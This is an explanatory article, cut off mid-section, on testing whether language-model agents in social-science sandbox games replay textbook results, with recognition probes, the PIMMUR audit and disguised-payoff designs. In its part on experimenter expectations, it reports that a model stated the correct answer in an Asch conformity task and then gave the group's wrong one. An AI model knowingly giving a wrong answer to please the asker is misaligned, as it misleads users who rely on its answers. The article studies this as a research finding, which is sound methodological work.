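# Do language-model agents replay textbook social science? Testing sandbox results for recall

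## Textbook games in sandboxes and the rival explanations of what agents do

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to choose actions. A sandbox is a simulated environment in which several agents act over repeated rounds while a researcher measures their joint outcome. Some social scientists use sandboxes to study human behaviour cheaply. Others study the agents themselves, because language models increasingly act for people in negotiations, budgeting and other settings where one agent's choice affects everyone's result.

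Many sandboxes take their scenario from a textbook, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the tragedy of the commons or a classic bargaining experiment. The models learned from text that includes those textbooks. So when a group of agents does what the textbook describes, the result may come from the incentives in the simulation or from the training text. Recall means behaviour that comes from text about a known scenario and not from the payoffs and history the agent is given.

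### What an agent and a sandbox consist of

An agent is mostly text. In each round, the simulation program puts together a prompt, sends it to the model and looks for an action in the reply. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reproduces a typical prompt for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The prompt opens by giving the model the persona of a strategic participant who wants the highest long-term payoff. It then lists the number of rounds, the payoff for each combination of moves, and the history of play so far. The last lines specify a fixed format for the reply, which must contain the word "Cooperate" or "Defect" and a short reason.

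The model retains nothing between calls. An agent's memory is whatever the program copies into the next prompt, so the researcher decides how far back it reaches and what form it takes. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), a set of social dilemmas played on a grid, every agent is a separate call to the same model, and no agent sees another's messages, notes or scores. Each agent keeps its own notes, and when a trial ends the model rewrites them into a short list of lessons and plans for the next one. A "society" of five agents is therefore often one model called with five different histories.

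The outcome measure is usually one or two numbers per run. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) in a set of games. The measures include the share of rounds in which agents cooperate, the share of their points they contribute in the first and last rounds, and whether the group settles on a common convention. Agents could also give reasons, which Bin Tareaf stored but never used to decide what an agent had done. Each number is then compared with a human benchmark, a published result from experiments with people.

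### Five games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation. A situation like this, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so, is called a social dilemma.

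When a game is repeated and everybody knows which round is last, self-interested players defect in that round because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Expecting this, they also defect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If nobody knows when the game will end, the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation. People don't fit either pattern neatly. Drawing on the experimental literature, Bin Tareaf gives a range of 20% to 50% for average cooperation rates, with cooperation declining over the rounds and defection rising in the last one.

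The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In Bin Tareaf's version four agents receive 20 points each in every one of ten rounds and decide how much to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool pays 0.4 points to every member, including the one who gave it. An agent's earnings in a round are

earnings = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

An agent gets back 0.4 of each point it contributes, a net loss of 0.6, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. If nobody contributes, each agent ends the round with 20 points. If all contribute everything, each ends with 0.4 × 80 = 32. A lone free-rider among three full contributors gets 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, and the contributors get 24 each. Contributing nothing is thus the equilibrium of a single round. People typically contribute about half of their points at first and less as the game goes on, falling to about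 15% by the tenth round in the figures Bin Tareaf uses. A second version adds punishment: after seeing the contributions, an agent can give up 1 point to take 3 away from another. Someone who cares only about points has no reason to do this at the end of the game. The option raised contributions in the human experiment used as the benchmark.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, here 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about points accepts anything above zero, and a proposer who expects this offers as little as possible. Experiments with people largely contradict this simple theory. Proposers offer 40% of the sum on average, and responders reject about 16% of offers, mostly the lopsided ones.

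Players in the naming game have no such conflict of interest. The program pairs agents at random, each proposes a name from a list, and both benefit if the names match. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) reproduces a version from an earlier study in which both players gain 100 points for a match and lose 50 for a mismatch. Two agents who choose at random between two letters match half the time and average 25 points each a round. Once they have settled on a letter, they each get 100. Any name is a Nash equilibrium when everyone uses it, so the theory predicts that agents will agree on a name but not which one. Bin Tareaf runs the game with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of the last five interactions, and counts a convention as formed when at least 95% of the last 50 interactions match. Human groups in the benchmark experiments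 always form a convention. A committed minority can later overturn the convention once it makes up roughly 21% to 25% of the population.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a simple version of the shared-resource problem. Players harvest from a stock of 100 units and keep what they take, unless the total exceeds 70, in which case the resource collapses and everyone gets nothing. Five agents who take 14 units each reach exactly 70 and keep it all, but if they take 20 each, they destroy the resource. Each agent is tempted to take more when the others hold back, since if four take 10 each, the fifth can safely take 30. Cooperation is easier to sustain in this one-round version than in the prisoner's dilemma. When the total is 70, an agent who takes one more unit loses everything, so stopping at the limit is an equilibrium. In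 repeated versions such as GovSim, a simulation of fishing from a common lake, the stock regrows between rounds, and overuse now leaves less for everyone later. The textbook account of these repeated versions is the tragedy of the commons, in which each user keeps all of an extra catch but bears only a share of the damage, and the stock runs out.

### The worry about remembered results

Barrie and Törnberg raised their objection in a dispute over whether naming-game agents had formed a convention or recalled one, but it applies well beyond that dispute. The agents might be settling on a name through their interactions, or they might be matching the payoff description to what their training text contains about coordination games. The record of moves would look the same in both cases. The underlying problem is called data leakage or contamination, which means that the training data contain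 the material, or the findings, on which someone later tests the model.

Leakage alone isn't enough to predict what an agent will do, partly because the literature on most of these games contains more than one answer. In the prisoner's dilemma, theory prescribes defection, but people in laboratory experiments often cooperate. In the ultimatum game, an agent that follows the theory accepts an offer of 5 points, while one that follows the human data rejects it. A "script" is a choice or course of events that the literature reports for a known scenario. Researchers who suspect that agents are replaying a script should specify which one, because otherwise almost any outcome will count as recall.

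Training data also contains a good deal of social knowledge that doesn't come from experiments. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) distinguishes between social knowledge that models learn explicitly, from the published theories and findings of social science, and knowledge they learn implicitly, from news, books, reviews and posts in which people bargain, share and complain about prices. An agent that makes fair offers because its training text is full of people objecting to unfair ones is not recalling the ultimatum game. Disguising the game will not remove that influence, and arguably shouldn't, because it is part of how the agent behaves everywhere.

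### Six explanations for the same behaviour

In the simplest form of recall, something in the prompt identifies the scenario and the agent produces what the literature reports for it. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, reports a result that looks like this. Bose adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge which of several lines matches a reference line after everyone else in the room, all of them actors, has given the same wrong answer. About a third of real participants go along with the group. In the language-model version, the wrong answers are scripted text, and Bose independently varied whether the prompt named the experiment and whether the task used the textbook lines or an invented equivalent with strings of symbols. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave the group's wrong answer in 46.2% of trials when the prompt named the experiment, used the lines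 and added a persona that valued harmony. When the invented symbols replaced the lines, the rate was 3.8%. If the model had a general tendency to conform, the rate should have fallen much less, though the comparison is slightly weakened because Llama models also made more errors on the symbols when working alone.

A model can react to a trigger word without knowing about any experiment. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had copies of the same model play the prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds. Three larger models, asked only for a move, cooperated every time. Doubling all the payoffs and adding one, which preserves the incentives, hardly changed this. Replacing "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square" cut the first player's cooperation to 52%, 36% and 47%, so the word "Cooperate" seems to have been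 enough to produce the original behaviour. That behaviour is hard to call a replay of game theory, because defection is the game-theoretic choice and the original prompt even stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium.

Agents may also act as the experimenter seems to expect, as human participants do when they guess what a study is about. In Bose's experiment, gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, never gave the group's wrong answer when the prompt presented the task as routine. When the prompt named the Asch conformity experiment, the model gave the wrong answer in 83.3% of trials on the textbook lines. In its replies, it stated the correct answer and then went with the group anyway.

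A second of Bose's tests suggests that the model was not simply recalling a published number. The framing effect is a tendency to prefer a sure outcome when a choice is described in terms of gains and a gamble when the same choice is described in terms of losses. In gpt-oss-120B, the effect was close to zero without the label. With the label, the gap between the two preferences was 62 percentage points on the textbook scenario and 79 on an invented one. If the model had been recalling the textbook figure, the effect should have been larger on the textbook scenario. The model could instead have learned that framing experiments generally show such a gap, and produced one on request. But Bose tested only one scenario of each kind. Bose also concedes that a label like "conformity experiment" contains the word "conformity", so what looks like obliging the experimenter may partly be another reaction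 to a word. These explanations cannot always be separated, and more than one can apply to the same agent.

An agent might instead apply a known theory correctly, for example by identifying a game as a dilemma and working out the equilibrium with a method it learned from text. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) examines conflict and cooperation of the kind studied in international relations, and reports that agents changed their behaviour with the strategic environment in ways that fit the main theories. This is good evidence that the agents weren't repeating a fixed answer, but it can't show whether they followed the theories or the incentives that the theories describe.

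Most sandbox researchers hope to find that agents compute their moves from the payoffs and the history. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that they do, based on tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while granting that the models certainly know a lot of the literature on that game. It offers three pieces of evidence: many of the situations were new, especially matches against other language models; models from different companies had distinct styles; and the models' written reasons showed them adapting to the opponent's pattern of play. Adaptation is the strongest evidence of the three. Distinct styles could reflect distinct habits, and a written reason is more text from the same model, which may not describe what produced the move. Even adaptation could partly be recall, since much of the literature on this game is advice on how to respond to a defector.

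Finally, an agent may not be responding to the situation. Bin Tareaf offered models a range of splits in the ultimatum game, first under the usual rules and then with a guaranteed 40 points for rejecting. Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, accepted all 540 offers under both sets of rules, including offers of 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40. This looks more like a habit of accepting than self-interest or adherence to a script. But the results under the usual rules alone would have looked like perfect self-interest, and a researcher who saw only the changed rules might have thought the model was following a script.

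### Remembering the answer and remembering the method

Horton and colleagues illustrate the difference between harmful and harmless memory with two students preparing for a game theory exam. The bad student has memorised that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and gives that answer even when the payoffs have changed and it is wrong. The better student has memorised what a Nash equilibrium is, and can find one in a game that was never in the course. Horton and colleagues think that language models are often more like the better student. They point out that models' choices differ from those of human participants even in experiments that are almost certainly in the training data. This difference rules out faithful copying of the human results, but the agents may still have copied some other text.

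They also checked for memorisation in one of their own simulations, which was based on a well-known survey question about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. They gave GPT-4 political identities from socialist to libertarian and asked it to rate the fairness of the increase. They then repeated this in ten other languages, with ten different goods and occasions, and with ten versions designed to produce a different answer. In all of them, agents on the political right tended to find the increase fairer, with small departures in the translated set. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the snow shovel example. But every variation kept the political labels, so the test can't show whether the pattern depends on the model having learned that socialists dislike price rises.

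A related concern is performativity, in which agents may behave as the theories they have read describe, so that a simulation confirms a theory by enacting it. Horton and colleagues accept this because, they argue, an agent that has absorbed a correct theory will predict people better. But they use agents to generate hypotheses about humans, which someone can then check on humans. A sandbox researcher who claims that agents *discovered* a convention, or that competition *drove* them to exhaust a fishery, has no such check, so performativity invalidates the claim. If the agents overfish because the tragedy of the commons is what happens in stories about fisheries, the simulation provides no evidence beyond those stories.

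An agent that correctly applies what it knows about coordination games will respond sensibly to new payoffs and pass most tests for recall. But if it also knows that repeated coordination tends to end in a shared convention, its agreement with the other agents is weak evidence that agreement arises spontaneously. This knowledge is not a problem for someone who only wants to know whether agents will follow incentives in an unfamiliar market.

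### Why one familiar run cannot decide

Suppose agents in a sandbox cooperate 95% of the time in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. They could be following a script from text about people who learn to cooperate, responding to the word "Cooperate", or guessing that the experimenter hopes for a friendly outcome. Agents with a good grasp of theory might cooperate because the prompt gives no final round and retaliation is possible. Agents that calculate from history might cooperate because their partners have done so in every round so far. Agents that always cooperate, whatever the prompt or history, would produce the same record.

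Filling a group with copies of one model makes this problem worse. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studies a game in which players pay into a pool over several rounds and risk losing their savings if the pool misses a target. When every player is a copy of the same model, an agent that weighs the size of the risk can produce the same record as one that follows a fixed rule. If all the copies cooperate from the first round, no one ever defects, so the game doesn't show how the agents would have responded to a defection. More rounds or more runs of the same setup don't help, because they only make the estimate of the 95% more precise.

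Changing the scenario helps when the explanations predict different responses to the change. The two most useful changes are a disguised variant, which keeps the payoffs but uses a new cover story or new action labels, and a divergent-payoff variant, which keeps the familiar look but makes following the script unprofitable.

| Explanation | New wording, same payoffs | Same wording, new payoffs |
|---|---|---|
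| Replaying a script | Play changes if the disguise works | Play stays with the script |
| Reacting to a trigger word | Play changes once the word is gone | Play stays the same |
| Acting as the experimenter seems to expect | Play changes if the purpose is no longer apparent | Depends on what the new payoffs suggest about the purpose |
| Applying a known theory | Play stays the same if the agent still recognises the structure | Play moves to the new equilibrium |
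| Computing from payoffs and history | Play stays the same | Play follows the new payoffs |
| Not responding | Play stays the same | Play stays the same |

Neither change is enough on its own. Disguising the game doesn't distinguish an agent that calculates from one that always makes the same move, because both behave as before. If only the payoffs change and the wording stays the same, we can't tell whether an agent is following a script, reacting to a trigger word, or simply unresponsive.

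### A worked example with invented numbers

A hypothetical experiment, with all figures invented, could cross the two changes. Half of the runs use the dilemma payoffs given above. The other half rearrange the same four numbers so that cooperating always earns a higher score than defecting. A cooperator gets 5 if the other player cooperates and 1 if not, while a defector gets 3 or 0 in the same two cases. Each set of payoffs appears both in familiar wording, with the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect", and in disguise, with a new cover story and the labels "Circle" and "Square". In the disguised runs, "cooperation" means choosing whichever label replaces "Cooperate".

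| Cooperation rate (invented) | Familiar wording | Disguise | Wording effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma payoffs | 95% | 45% | 50 points |
| Cooperating always pays | 96% | 90% | 6 points |
| Payoff effect | 1 point | 45 points | |

The wording effect is the familiar rate minus the disguised rate, which is 95 − 45 = 50 points under dilemma payoffs and 96 − 90 = 6 points when cooperating always earns more. The payoff effect is the rate when cooperating earns more minus the rate in the dilemma, which is 96 − 95 = 1 point in familiar wording and 90 − 45 = 45 points in disguise. The payoffs matter a great deal in disguise and next to nothing in familiar wording, and the 44-point gap between those two payoff effects is the most informative number in the experiment. Averaging would hide that gap. It would give a wording effect of 28 points and a payoff effect of 23, suggesting that both matter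 about equally, which is wrong for every cell of the table.

The invented agents can evidently respond to payoffs, since they double their cooperation in the disguised game when cooperating becomes profitable. When the prompt uses the familiar words, they cooperate whether or not it is profitable. The 95% cooperation rate in the ordinary dilemma is therefore little evidence of how they weigh incentives, and a researcher who published it as evidence of cooperative agents would have been reporting mostly the effect of the wording.

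Running only half of the design would have been misleading. The familiar wording alone would have given 95% and 96%, which would have suggested that the agents ignore payoffs altogether. The dilemma alone would have shown a fall from 95% to 45%, but the 45% would have been hard to interpret because random choice would give about the same result. The 90% cooperation that the payoffs alone produce rules out random choice. It also leaves only 10 points for the wording to add, so the 6-point wording effect doesn't mean that the wording has lost its influence.

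The four cells leave some questions open. The disguise replaced both the story and the labels, so the 50 points could come from a script attached to the story or from the word "Cooperate". Separating these explanations takes two more conditions, one with the old story and new labels and one with a new story and the old labels. The design also can't distinguish an agent that applies a theory from one that works directly from the payoffs, since both would still respond when the game is disguised. The percentages also need to come from enough independent runs. Fifty rounds between the same two agents count as one run, because each round depends on the last.

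### People who have read the textbook

Human participants may also have read about the game they are playing. Barrie and Törnberg cite a study of economics students on this point and describe it as finding that they reach equilibrium more often in coordination games. But the original study, Carter and Irons (1991), *Are Economists Different, and If So, Why?*, used an ultimatum bargaining game and found that economics students behaved more in line with the self-interest model than others did. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, add that the sum to be divided was $10 and that the difference appeared among both proposers and responders. They also caution that the role of proposer went to those who scored higher on a word game, and that economics students may have been more inclined to think a good score entitled them to more.

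Frank and colleagues ran their own prisoner's dilemma for real money. Economics majors defected in 60.4% of choices and other students in 38.8%. When players could promise each other beforehand to cooperate, the rates were nearly equal, at 28.6% and 25.9%, even though nobody could enforce the promises. The economics students had therefore not learned a fixed answer to the game.

It is less clear that they had learned it at all, since selfish people may be more likely to study economics. Carter and Irons concluded that "economists are born, not made" (quoted in Frey and Meier, 2003). An experiment that assigned lessons at random provides better evidence that reading has an effect. In *The Rapid Evolution of Homo Economicus* (2016), Ifcher and Zarghamee gave participants a brief lesson in standard economic assumptions, which made their play measurably more self-interested.

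The sociologist Anthony Giddens considered it a basic condition of social science that people, unlike atoms, take up the concepts that describe them and change what they do. Barrie and Törnberg extend this point to language models. Ifcher and Zarghamee could choose which participants received the lesson, but a researcher using an off-the-shelf model has no version that wasn't trained on the textbook material, and so has to vary the game instead.

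## Testing whether the model recognises the scenario

Before changing a game, a researcher can test whether the model recognises it by asking, outside the simulation, which known study or theory the agent's instructions resemble. This recognition probe needs no new software and at most a few hundred short calls to the model. It shows what the model can identify when asked. It doesn't show whether that knowledge affects how agents play, and there is less evidence on that.

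### How to run the probe

The probe should use the exact text that an agent receives, including the persona, payoffs and formatting rules, and should run on the same version of the model that plays the game. A summary of the scenario isn't enough, because the model may recognise the original from a single word such as "defect". From the second round on, agents also see a history of play, which can make the scenario easier to identify, so a prompt from the middle of a run should be probed separately.

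*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of published simulations of agent groups, prints the question it added below the agent's instructions. The question asks the model to set those instructions aside, infer what the user intends, judge whether the design replicates a social experiment, and name the phenomenon under study. The last request assumes there is a phenomenon to name, which encourages guessing. A more neutral question would ask whether the instructions resemble anything familiar and allow "nothing" as an answer. Direct questions such as "Is this the prisoner's dilemma?" should come last, since they supply the name.

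The probe should also include a question about the outcome the model predicts, which the audit leaves out. Naming the scenario is not enough to test whether the agents are following a script. Suppose a model identifies the tragedy of the commons and predicts that the stock will run out. If the agents then keep the stock healthy for fifty rounds, they are not replaying that script, even though the model recognised the scenario.

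Replies vary from call to call, so the researcher repeats the question, perhaps 20 times in separate conversations, and reports how often the model gets it right. The researcher should fix the scoring rule beforehand. In the audit's pilot review, human annotators counted a model as aware only if it named the phenomenon and accurately described the mechanism behind it. A study of recall could use finer grades, separately scoring whether the model identifies the general topic, the game or theory, the specific experiment, and the predicted outcome.

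If a second model does the scoring, people should check a sample, because models can disagree with human judges. In a related test, the auditors asked six models whether prompts steered agents towards a desired result, and compared their verdicts with human ones on 33 simulations. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.24 to 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The models often counted a personality description as steering, but the human experts did not.

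The probe also needs control prompts that look like the real ones but aren't based on any known study. They should have roles, rounds and payoffs, with rules the researcher made up. If the model confidently names a famous experiment for these too, some of its correct answers on the real prompts are probably lucky guesses.

Controls also help show whether the model remembers a study or is working out its purpose from the prompt. Someone who had never studied psychology could tell that a prompt reporting that ten other agents chose answer B is about peer influence. If the model describes the purpose of invented scenarios as accurately as that of published ones, the probe is measuring reading comprehension. *The PIMMUR Principles* describes no control prompts, so its recognition rates mix memory with comprehension in unknown proportions.

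### Searching the agents' reasoning

A probe shows what a model can identify when asked. To find out whether agents raise the subject during play, the researcher can search their written reasoning for the names of games, theories and authors, and for words such as "experiment" and "participants".

Someone then has to read the matches. An agent that writes "this is a prisoner's dilemma, so I defect" may be repeating an answer, while one that writes the same words and then compares the four payoffs is using a method. A mention is weaker evidence if it comes after the agent has chosen its move than if it comes before. Comparing runs with and without such mentions is also useful, although a difference between them wouldn't prove that the mentions caused it.

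Keyword searches can fail without warning. Refusal turned out to be the main finding of Bose's experiment on favouritism between arbitrary groups, but the program had classified the model's refusals as unreadable answers because they contained curly apostrophes and the search list had straight ones.

### Naming the study in the prompt

Researchers can also add a sentence telling the agents which experiment they are in, and compare how the agents play with and without it. The difference is an estimate of how much being told about the experiment changes their behaviour.

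Psychologists have long had the same concern about human participants. Demand characteristics are cues that lead participants to guess an experiment's purpose and, often unintentionally, adjust their behaviour to fit it. In the Hawthorne effect, people change their behaviour simply because they know someone is watching. Martin Orne reported in 1959, in work on hypnosis, that the effect under study appeared only among participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. A recognition probe tests for something similar in a model.

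The two effects need different controls. A prompt can test for something like the Hawthorne effect by mentioning an experiment without naming it. Naming the wrong experiment tests whether agents follow the label or the task. Bose proposes a wrong-label condition, such as calling a conformity task an anchoring study, but has not run it.

Bose compared named and unnamed versions of five classic effects, and the name mattered for only some of them. gpt-oss-120B was the model that conformed readily once the prompt mentioned Asch, and naming the experiment also raised its conformity on the invented symbols from zero to 39.2%. Two Llama models without a persona stayed within one percentage point of zero with or without the name.

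The label hardly changed anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. On general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120B ignored the number. On invented quantities it more or less repeated the number, whether or not the prompt named the effect. Bose points out that this may be sensible, because the number was the only information available. Under every label, the same model showed essentially no sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of what one has already spent.

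Naming the study can also change which trials produce an answer, so a researcher who compares only the completed answers is comparing sets that were filtered differently. In the favouritism experiment, agents without a persona divided points between two groups. Naming the study raised refusals from 14.4% to 23.8% when the groups were defined by a preference for Klee or Kandinsky, as in the textbook version. It lowered refusals from 19.4% to 10.0% when the groups had nonsense names and a coin flip decided membership.

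In strategic games, the choice of model can matter more than what the prompt reveals. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to stop the game and take the larger share or to pass and let the total grow. The researchers measured the probability that each model gave to the word for stopping at each of six decision points, which can pick up small shifts without hundreds of repeated games. They used blinded and unblinded prompts, and two versions of the ending. Behaviour differed more between models than between prompts or endings. GPT-5.1 stood out by passing every time in one version of the game, although under standard theory a player should stop at once.

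The naming test is easiest to interpret alongside the probe. If the model doesn't recognise the original prompt and naming the study changes nothing, recall of that study probably doesn't explain the agents' behaviour. If the model doesn't recognise the prompt but naming the study changes play, knowledge of the study could affect play but probably didn't in the original run. The results are harder to interpret when the model recognises the prompt without help. If naming the study then changes nothing, the knowledge may already have had its full effect, or it may have none. If naming does change play, the label adds something beyond recognition, perhaps by acting as an instruction.

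### What the PIMMUR audit found

The audit began as a paper by Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025). Its January 2026 version covered 42 studies and reported that models identified the underlying experiment in 47.6% of cases. For the September 2026 version, the researchers searched four databases, screened 2,575 records and kept 576 simulation studies from 350 papers. They judged each study against six requirements, whose initials spell PIMMUR.

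| Requirement | What it asks for | Studies that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or values | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another and not to statistics supplied by the researcher | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update what they have learned | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't push agents towards the result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models can't tell what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
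| Realism | Claims about human societies rest on human data | 36.1% |

Only 14 studies met all six. The auditors think even these rates are too generous because many papers leave out details such as the full prompts.

For the unawareness test, the auditors put their question to six recent models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models identified the aim of a simulation in 65.2% of cases on average, with rates ranging from 60.4% for Claude to 72.0% for Gemini. A study failed the requirement if at least half of the models identified its aim. The published percentages imply that the test covered about 475 of the 576 studies, and the counts below are also inferred from percentages.

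| Kind of simulation | Studies tested | Average recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, including the ultimatum game | 14 | 95.2% |
| Public goods and shared resources | 19 | 91.2% |
| Conformity and peer influence | 32 | 83.9% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, reciprocity and trust | 24 | 77.1% |
| Coordination games | 5 | 63.3% |
| Markets and prices | 30 | 62.2% |
| Open-ended agent societies | 8 | 25.0% |
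| Crowd movement | 4 | 8.3% |

A researcher who builds a sandbox on a public goods game or a common fishery should therefore assume that a current model can recognise the scenario. The lower figure for coordination games comes from only five studies, and Barrie and Törnberg also found that models often recognised such games as experimental tasks. The low rates at the bottom of the table don't rule out recall in those simulations. A simulation of an open-ended society has no single aim for a model to name, so the model can fail the probe even if individual scenes are familiar.

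The auditors argue that the problem grows as models improve. In their pilot review of 39 papers, five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, recognised 50.8% of cases. Newer models recognised 65.2%, but they were tested on a different and much larger set of studies, which may explain part of the rise. Running both generations on the same 39 papers would show whether the newer models recognise more cases.

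### Whether recognition changes behaviour

To see whether these flaws affect results, the auditors re-ran five published experiments with a modified design. Two of the five concern the prompt's instructions and have little to do with recognition. In a simulation of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. When the auditors removed that sentence, the share who believed the false story fell from 56.1% to 32.8%. In a game of telephone, the original prompt told agents to pass a message on "as accurately as possible", and the message drifted faster once the auditors removed those words. In both cases, the original agents were largely following the prompt.

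The experiment on social balance is more relevant. Fritz Heider's balance theory, which James Davis later extended, holds that relationships among three people settle into stable patterns. All three may be friends, two friends may share an enemy, or, in Davis's version, all three may be enemies. Cisneros-Velarde tested whether language-model agents end up in such patterns. In the original prompt, Cisneros-Velarde told an agent its own opinions of two others and what one of them thought of the other, then asked whether the agent's new opinion would be positive or negative. That prompt comes close to stating the theory, and all six of the audit's models identified it.

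In the re-run, three agents each held a positive or negative opinion of the other two, which makes six opinions and 2⁶ = 64 possible starting points. The auditors ran each starting point ten times, with ten steps per run. With the original prompts, 60.7% of runs ended in balance, compared with 34.4% with the redesign. The auditors also report that agents under the original design frequently cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. Agents under the redesign were friendlier, and one whose two friends disliked each other would typically remark on the tension and keep both friendships.

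The redesign changed several things at once. Each agent received a name, a personality and a running picture of the group. The agents wrote their opinions in ordinary language, and sentiment-analysis software turned the text into a positive or negative score. The prompt no longer included how the other two agents felt about each other, so each agent had to infer this from a five-round group conversation.

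To separate these changes, the auditors introduced them in steps. Changing the form of interaction alone had a negligible effect. Varied profiles came with a fall of 14 points, and the unawareness step with a fall of 26. These can't be separate contributions, because their sum would exceed the total fall. Each variant built on the previous one, and 26 points is almost exactly the whole difference, so both numbers are most likely measured from the original design. In that case, unawareness adds only about 12 points to the fall already seen with varied profiles. *The PIMMUR Principles* attributes the drop mainly to unawareness, but if both numbers are measured this way, the evidence for that is weaker than it looks.

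It is also unclear what the unawareness step removed. The paper classes the stated relationships as an interaction problem in its results section but lists their removal under unawareness in its methods section. Either way, removing them takes away both a clue to the theory and information that agents need to form balanced relationships. An agent trying to side with its friend against a common enemy would find that harder if it had to guess who the enemy was. The fall in balance could therefore come from agents recognising the theory less or from their knowing less about the group.

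Another problem is that the agents ran on Llama 3 70B, which was not one of the six models that answered the probe. The citations of Heider are better evidence because they come from the agents themselves. Comparing the number of citations in each run with how that run ended would help to show whether the agents that named the theory were the ones that followed it.

Balance also persists in the redesign, although the auditors say it vanishes. If balance requires mutual feelings, only 5 of the 64 starting points are balanced, or about 8%. The redesigned agents reached balance about four times as often. General friendliness might explain that, since three agents who like one another are balanced whether or not they are following Heider's theory.

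The re-run of a herd experiment has a similar weakness. The original prompt listed other agents' answers to a multiple-choice question. In the re-run, those agents argued for an answer during a five-round discussion. GPT-4o mini's odds of switching to the group's answer were 1.54 times as high with the list as with the discussion. But the discussion may have made the majority's view less clear than the list did, which could also explain the difference.

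In the last experiment, the main pattern appeared even when the prompt hid the theory. The experiment tested whether new members of a network of 300 agents would tend to befriend agents who were already popular. The original prompt listed every agent's number of connections, which is a strong hint at the answer. The redesign replaced those numbers with impressions from conversations. Both versions produced networks in which a few agents had very many connections, and the auditors found no statistical difference in how steeply the connection counts fell off.

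Even a harmless change of wording can change behaviour substantially. *Stop drawing scientific claims from LLM social simulations without robustness audits* (Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that small changes to the persona format and game description in a repeated prisoner's dilemma shifted cooperation by up to 76 percentage points. The change that produced this largest shift moved cooperation in another model by only 1 point. The effect of a redesign therefore needs to be compared with the effect of paraphrases that leave the scenario as recognisable as before. The PIMMUR auditors made this comparison for fake news and network growth, but did not report one for social balance, where they rely most on recognition to explain the results.

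*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) argues that concealing an experiment's purpose, which reduces demand effects in people, can create new confounding in a language model. Its main example is a set of prompts that estimate demand for a product by changing only the price. If the prompt doesn't explain the experiment, the model has to infer the rest of the situation, and its assumptions may change along with the price. Differences in its answers may therefore not be due to price alone.

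### Recognising without acting, and acting without saying

A model can name a game and still let the prompt determine how it plays. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's models cooperated even though the prompt told them defection was the equilibrium. Bose's unlabelled runs may be another case. None of the three models went along with the group on the textbook lines, although conformity studies are among those that current models recognise most often. Bose didn't ask these models what they recognised, but if they did know the experiment, the knowledge had no visible effect until Bose added a label or a persona.

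The opposite error, missing a theory that the agent did use, is harder to detect. In many sandboxes agents give only a move, so there is no reasoning to search. Where they do give reasoning, it may leave out what influenced the move. If an agent's notes don't name a theory, that is therefore only weak evidence that the agent didn't use it.

A model's failure to recognise the scenario doesn't rule out recall either. Text about fisheries or rivalries can shape an agent's choices even if the model can't say which study the prompt resembles. Models will usually recognise a commons or public goods sandbox, which shows only that recall is possible. If the model doesn't recognise an unfamiliar scenario, that result is reassuring if the same model reliably identifies a few textbook games when given the same probe. Without these positive controls, the researcher can't tell whether the model was simply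 bad at answering the question.

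## Disguising the scenario while keeping its payoffs

If agents play a disguised game differently from the original, even though the payoffs are the same, something in the original wording probably affected them. It could be the game's name, the story, the action labels or the particular numbers. If the disguise replaces all of these at once, researchers can't tell which of them had an effect.

### Building the disguise in steps

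Lekeas and Stamatopoulos wrote a prisoner's dilemma prompt that contains nearly everything a disguise has to remove. It names the game, calls it a classic social dilemma, states the equilibrium, labels the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect", and uses the textbook payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1.

Removing the game's name is easy, but related terms such as "social dilemma" and "free-rider" have to go too, along with hints about the solution. These hints include statements of the equilibrium and remarks on what a game is for. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The same researchers mention in their prompt for this game that it tests randomisation.

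The new cover story must give agents the same information as the old one. If the original announces ten rounds and a new version about two shopkeepers omits the number, the game has changed, because knowing which round is last changes what self-interested players should do. The new story must also let agents see exactly as much of one another's moves as the original did.

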